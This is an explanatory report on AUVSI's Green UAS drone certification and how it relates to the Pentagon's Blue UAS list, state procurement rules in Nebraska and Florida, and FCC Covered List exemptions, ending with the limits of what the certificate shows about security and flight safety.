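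AUVSI has become more careful in its wording too. In July 2025 it said that certified drones were Blue UAS Cleared. When it introduced its two tiers in December, days after the handover, it described Green UAS Cleared as an "on-ramp into the Blue UAS process", according to Inside Unmanned Systems. It also said that Green UAS offers a clear path to Blue UAS Cleared certification. Under either description, a manufacturer with Green status still has to complete the Blue process. Most likely, Green status now serves as evidence in a Blue application, and AUVSI can reuse much of its Green review when it writes the assessor's report.

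Skyfish's case fits either reading. On 28 May 2026, four years after Skyfish complained that DIU lacked the resources to evaluate its aircraft, the company and AUVSI announced that it had both Green certification and Blue Cleared status. *Skyfish Achieves Blue UAS Cleared Status and Green UAS Certification* (McNabb, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Orest Pilskalns, as saying that a government agency had vetted its supply chain. That suggests a separate government review, but he may have meant only that DCMA had accepted AUVSI's findings.

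It is also unclear which Green tier counts toward Blue listing. AUVSI designed Green UAS Cleared for companies seeking a place on the Blue list, so a manufacturer that wants only military sales has little reason to pay for the fuller Green UAS Certified review. DIU's promise referred to Green certification, but DIU made it before the tiers existed, so it doesn't settle the question. The fuller review doesn't seem to be an obstacle, since McNabb's description of the Skyfish process includes remote operations, which AUVSI examines in more depth for Green UAS Certified.

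Before paying for a Green review as a way onto the Blue list, a manufacturer should get written confirmation from DCMA that the review can lead to listing. A buyer can look for the exact model on DCMA's website. Blue listing also matters outside the military, because the FCC (2026) exempts drones on the Blue UAS Cleared List from its list of risky equipment until 1 January 2027.

The rules may soon change again. On 29 June 2026 Hegseth created the post of portfolio manager for unmanned systems through the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The manager will oversee all of the department's drone marketplaces, merge them into one and set the requirements for submitting products. The order doesn't name the Blue list, but DCMA has been turning the list into such a marketplace.

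## What certification gets a manufacturer and what it shows

### The certified drones

Green UAS started slowly. It had certified one aircraft after about a year, and 15 more companies were seeking certification, according to *Somewhere Over the Rainbow*, a 2024 Inside Unmanned Systems feature on the Blue and Green programmes. The first aircraft certified was Skyfront's Perimeter 8, a hybrid-electric drone for long flights. Hoverfly's Spectre, which flies attached to a cable from the ground, was the first tethered drone on either the Green or the Blue list, according to State Aviation Journal's *AUVSI Announces Green UAS Certification for Hoverfly Spectre Tethered Drone*.

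AUVSI certified four more aircraft in December 2024. Ascent's Spirit is a compact, rugged drone with two rotors stacked on one axis, and AgEagle's eBee TAC is a small fixed-wing aircraft for mapping. Inspired Flight's IF800 Tomcat suits utility inspection, and its IF1200A lifts heavier sensors. The WingtraRAY, a surveying drone, followed on 10 July 2025.

By June 2026, MFE's *Green UAS* (2026), a dealer's guide, listed 14 certified aircraft from 11 manufacturers. They included Freefly's heavy-lift Alta X and American Robotics' Optimus 1-EX, which carries out repeat inspections automatically. The guide leaves out Skyfish, whose certification AUVSI announced that May, so the true number was probably at least 15. AUVSI's own list is a better source for buyers.

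All 14 aircraft also hold Blue status, according to the Nebraska Department of Transportation's *Nebraska Secure Drone Purchase Act List* (2026), a record of drones that the state's agencies may buy. It gives a validation date for each, which can be compared with the Green certificate:

| Drone | Main use | Green certificate | Nebraska's date for Blue status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyfront Perimeter 8 | Long flights | By spring 2024 | 12 May 2025 (Select) |
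| Hoverfly Spectre | Tethered flight | Before February 2025 | 14 February 2025 (Select) |
| Ascent Spirit | Inspection in rough conditions | December 2024 | 25 August 2022 |
| AgEagle eBee TAC | Mapping | December 2024 | 25 August 2022 |
| Inspired Flight IF800 | Utility inspection, mapping | December 2024 | 19 January 2024 |
| Inspired Flight IF1200A | Heavy sensors | December 2024 | 19 January 2024 |
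| WingtraRAY | Surveying | 10 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |

The four drones from December 2024 were on the Blue list before they had Green certificates, so Green certification cannot be what first got them there. Their makers may have wanted it to protect their places. DIU was about to refresh the Blue list, and in June 2024 Michelson said it was "prioritizing UAS that have already been vetted" for cybersecurity and compliant parts. If that was Ascent's plan, it didn't work: the Spirit's temporary removal from the Blue list came three months after AUVSI certified it. (Nebraska still gives the 2022 date, so its dates don't prove continuous listing.)

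The WingtraRAY is the clearest case of Green certification leading to Blue status. Nebraska dates the drone's Blue status to the day AUVSI announced that DIU would accept Green certificates.

### Who accepts the certificate

On 3 June 2024, AUVSI (2024) published a purchasing memo "with validation from" DIU for federal, state, local and tribal agencies, emergency services, and companies that fly sensitive missions. According to Unmanned Airspace's *AUVSI and DIU issue guidance on secure drone procurement for agencies*, the memo repeated AUVSI's argument from the launch of Green UAS that civil buyers were relying on a list DIU had no mandate or money to expand for them.

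AUVSI was recommending its own product, but it had real support from DIU. Trent Emeneker, a contractor who ran the Blue programme for DIU, told Inside Unmanned Systems that he trusted AUVSI's work and called Green certification "a real badge for no-kidding NDAA compliance". He also said his team would look to Green drones when a military unit asked informally for help finding a product. Still, no agency had to follow the memo's advice.

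Nebraska has written its own rule. From 1 January 2027 its agencies may buy only drones on the state's list, and local governments must comply as far as practicable, according to State Aviation Journal's *NDOT Aeronautics Division Strengthens Drone Security Through Approved Drone List*. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, accepts either Blue UAS clearance or compliance with the 2024 defence authorization act as grounds for listing. Every entry on the list rests either on Blue status or on what the Nebraska Department of Transportation calls "NDAA Vendor Disclosure". Thirteen entries rest on vendor disclosure, and no entry on the list cites a Green certificate.

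A manufacturer can therefore get onto Nebraska's list by disclosing its own compliance, without paying AUVSI for a review, and Nebraska gives no extra credit for an outside review. Self-disclosure is weaker evidence than a Green certificate. Emeneker said that many companies wrongly claim to be NDAA-compliant "through no fault of their own", because their supply chains are so complex, and that DIU had found no good way to check compliance except by taking drones apart.

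Florida's rules also developed without a clear role for Green UAS. *Compromised Air Space*, an article for police, reports that a state rule that took effect in April 2023 grounded 63 drones at the Broward County Sheriff's Office and all 31 in Collier County. Florida had first planned to restrict agencies to approved manufacturers, but switched to conditions on country of origin, security and data collection. A Green certificate could help a police department argue that a drone meets such conditions. Florida's public universities adopted requirements that refer to the Blue list, according to UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute. The institute still credits both programmes with widening the choice of vetted drones.

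Private companies have more freedom in choosing drones. MFE tells its customers that most commercial and industrial operators don't have to use Green drones, and that payload or technical support may matter more to them. A power company that wants an outside check on a manufacturer's claims can choose to make Green certification a condition of purchase.

The benefit for federal sales again comes through Blue status. When DIU recognised Green certification in July 2025, AUVSI pointed out that Blue Cleared drones qualify for the GSA purchasing schedules (release in the Journal of Cyber Policy).

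### The FCC Covered List

Since December 2025, Blue status has also affected which drones companies can sell in the United States. Drones transmit by radio, so a new model must first be authorised by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC doesn't authorise equipment on its Covered List, which contains products that national security agencies have judged an unacceptable risk.

On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-produced drones and critical drone components to its Covered List. Section 848 bars products from four countries, but this measure applies to every foreign country, including allies. It blocks only new models, so companies can keep selling models the FCC has already authorised, and owners can keep flying them.

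The FCC (2026) set out the current exemptions in a notice of 21 July 2026:

- drones and components on the Blue list, until 1 January 2028
- "domestic end products" under the Buy American standard, until the same date
- products with a conditional approval from the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security
- toy drones

The FCC created the first two exemptions in January 2026. They were due to end on 1 January 2027, but the July notice extended them by a year. To meet the Buy American standard, a company must assemble the drone in the United States, and American parts must make up at least 65% of the value of its components. Conditional approvals are for manufacturers that commit to moving production to the United States. Since July, these approvals last as long as the company keeps to its plan and the product passes updated vetting. The FCC uses "Blue UAS Cleared List" to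 mean both the list of complete drones and the Framework list of components.

A Green certificate isn't grounds for an exemption, but it can still help, as the WingtraRAY shows. Wingtra is a Swiss company, and Nebraska lists Switzerland as the drone's country of manufacture. AUVSI accepts foreign applicants, and Switzerland isn't one of section 848's four countries, so the drone's origin didn't rule out a Green certificate. The FCC's measure, however, covers all foreign drones, including Swiss ones. A drone made in Switzerland can't meet the Buy American standard, and Wingtra isn't among the companies with conditional approvals in the July notice.

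If Nebraska's record is right and the WingtraRAY is still on the Pentagon's Blue list, it is exempt until 2028. Its Green certificate led to this exemption only because DIU was then adding Green-certified drones to the Blue list.

Wingtra may not have needed the exemption for this model. In July 2025 AUVSI described the aircraft as "ready for deployment today", which suggests that the FCC had already authorised it. In that case, Wingtra could have kept selling it without Blue status. The exemption would matter more for a successor, or for a version with a new radio that needed fresh authorisation. But the new aircraft would need its own Blue listing, which DCMA doesn't promise to Green drones, and a Green certificate alone wouldn't qualify it for the FCC exemption.

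Most Green manufacturers have less at stake here. According to Nebraska, 11 of the 14 aircraft on MFE's list are made in the United States, and the other three are Swiss. The American companies still have to check their suppliers, because the Covered List includes critical components produced abroad.

Blue status may soon protect older models too. In a fact sheet issued with the July notice, the FCC (2026) proposed banning the import and sale of some foreign drones that it has already authorised. The banned products would include drones with thermal cameras or lidar (laser scanning), docking stations, and aircraft weighing 55 pounds (25 kg) or more. Surveyors and inspectors use many of these products. The ban would not apply to Blue-listed products or to sales to the federal government.

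### Blue status for police and utilities

Skydio, the largest American drone manufacturer, announced on 23 July 2026 that its X10 drone, the X10's docking station and the R10 indoor drone had joined the Blue Cleared List (Skydio, 2026). Police use the dock for "drone as first responder" programmes, in which a remote operator launches a drone towards an emergency, and utilities use it to inspect equipment from a distance.

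AUVSI created Green UAS for these customers, and it recommends its fuller review for the kind of connected missions they fly. Yet Skydio went to the Blue list, and none of its drones appears on MFE's Green list. Nebraska had already accepted the X10 and R10 in December 2025 based on vendor disclosures, so Skydio didn't need Blue status to sell them there.

Skydio says that a growing number of federal and state grant programmes require or prefer Blue-listed drones. It names Justice Department and Homeland Security grants that help pay for police equipment. As a drone manufacturer, Skydio has a commercial interest in this claim, and its announcement doesn't separate the programmes that require Blue status from those that only prefer it. The American Security Drone Act restricts which manufacturers can receive grant money, but it doesn't require Blue status. Even a preference can decide a sale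 when a police department depends on the grant. DroneXL (2026) goes further and calls Blue clearance "the gate to the American public safety market".

The Blue list now serves many of the buyers whom AUVSI and DIU tried to steer towards Green in 2024. This makes Green certification less valuable to a manufacturer that can get Blue status directly. But the fuller tier, Green UAS Certified, covers remote operations, which DCMA did not include in its four checks for the Blue list. A police department that streams video from a docked drone through a cloud service could learn something from a Certified review that it might not learn from Blue status alone.

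### What "trusted" covers

AUVSI often describes the drones it certifies as trusted. It called the WingtraRAY's certification a step towards a "resilient, trusted uncrewed systems ecosystem". Many of these drones fly themselves for at least part of a mission, so a buyer could take "trusted" to mean that AUVSI has checked how well they do it.

AUVSI's published criteria cover where the parts come from, who owns the companies involved, and how well the drone, its connections and its manufacturer resist attack. They don't cover flight safety, such as whether a motor is likely to fail or how the aircraft handles strong wind. They also don't cover how reliably the drone detects obstacles and chooses a path around them.

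AUVSI's wording adds to the confusion. Its announcement for the WingtraRAY lists "remote operations safety" among the criteria, while its announcement for the Spectre lists "remote operations security". The two phrases probably refer to the same cybersecurity review, because AUVSI's fuller descriptions of this part of the assessment concern connectivity.

A drone can meet the published Green criteria and still fail at its job. One inspecting a power line at dusk, for example, could hit the line because its cameras don't pick out a thin wire in poor light, even if all its parts come from permitted countries and nobody can break its encryption.

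Security and safety overlap because an attacker who takes over a drone can crash it, so protecting the command link also protects people below. Taiwan's optional test, which uses a false satellite signal, comes closer to checking how a drone makes decisions, but it covers only one kind of deception and shows little about ordinary flying.

The Federal Aviation Administration is responsible for flight safety in the United States. AUVSI mentioned the WingtraRAY's approvals for flying over people as a product feature, but those approvals are separate from the Green certificate. Autonomy also has to be tested separately. Skydio says the R10 uses AI to avoid obstacles in complete darkness. To measure how reliably it does this, a tester would have to fly it many times through different rooms and count the collisions. The published criteria for Green and Blue status don't require such a trial.

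The same limit applies to AUVSI's Trusted Cyber certificate of May 2023, which is also open to uncrewed vehicles on land and at sea. The certificate could show that the maker of an autonomous delivery vehicle protects its networks and software updates, but not that the vehicle reliably stops for pedestrians. This limit will matter more if AUVSI extends Green UAS to larger drones and to automated cars and trucks, a plan Robbins described in 2024.

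### How strong the evidence is

The certificate provides some evidence about a drone's security and the origin of its parts, because an outsider has looked for problems that the manufacturer may not know about. Emeneker's experience suggests that such problems are common. Some companies may also lie. On 21 July 2026 the FCC began proceedings to revoke two authorisations held by Odyssey Robot, which it accuses of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States.

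At least seven of the 14 Green drones on MFE's list also passed a separate government review. The four from December 2024 were already Blue. The other three, Freefly's Alta X, Vantage's Vesper and the WingtraOne Gen II, became Blue in August 2022, according to Nebraska, before Green UAS existed. DIU and AUVSI reached the same conclusion about these seven aircraft at different times, though they used similar criteria and may not have examined identical versions. The WingtraRAY's Blue status is weaker confirmation because DIU had agreed to accept AUVSI's finding without a second assessment.

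It is harder to judge how demanding the Green assessment is. The single certificate issued in the first year suggests that AUVSI wasn't approving every applicant, but slow paperwork or a shortage of assessors could also explain it. A pass rate would help only if AUVSI also reported why products failed and how many passed after repairs.

AUVSI's announcements describe what the assessors examined, but not which flaws they found or which remained, so a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether a drone passed easily or barely. The most useful evidence would come from a laboratory with no ties to AUVSI that attacked certified and uncertified drones in the same way and published the results. Those results would show how many flaws the Green UAS assessors miss, and whether certified drones are harder to hack than compliant drones whose manufacturers never applied.

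Changes to the Blue list are visible, but AUVSI's announcements don't explain whether it would tell existing owners if it found a barred part through its supply-chain monitoring or withdrew a certificate. A utility buying 20 certified drones should have the manufacturer promise in the purchase contract to warn it of either event, and should ask to see the assessors' report before signing.
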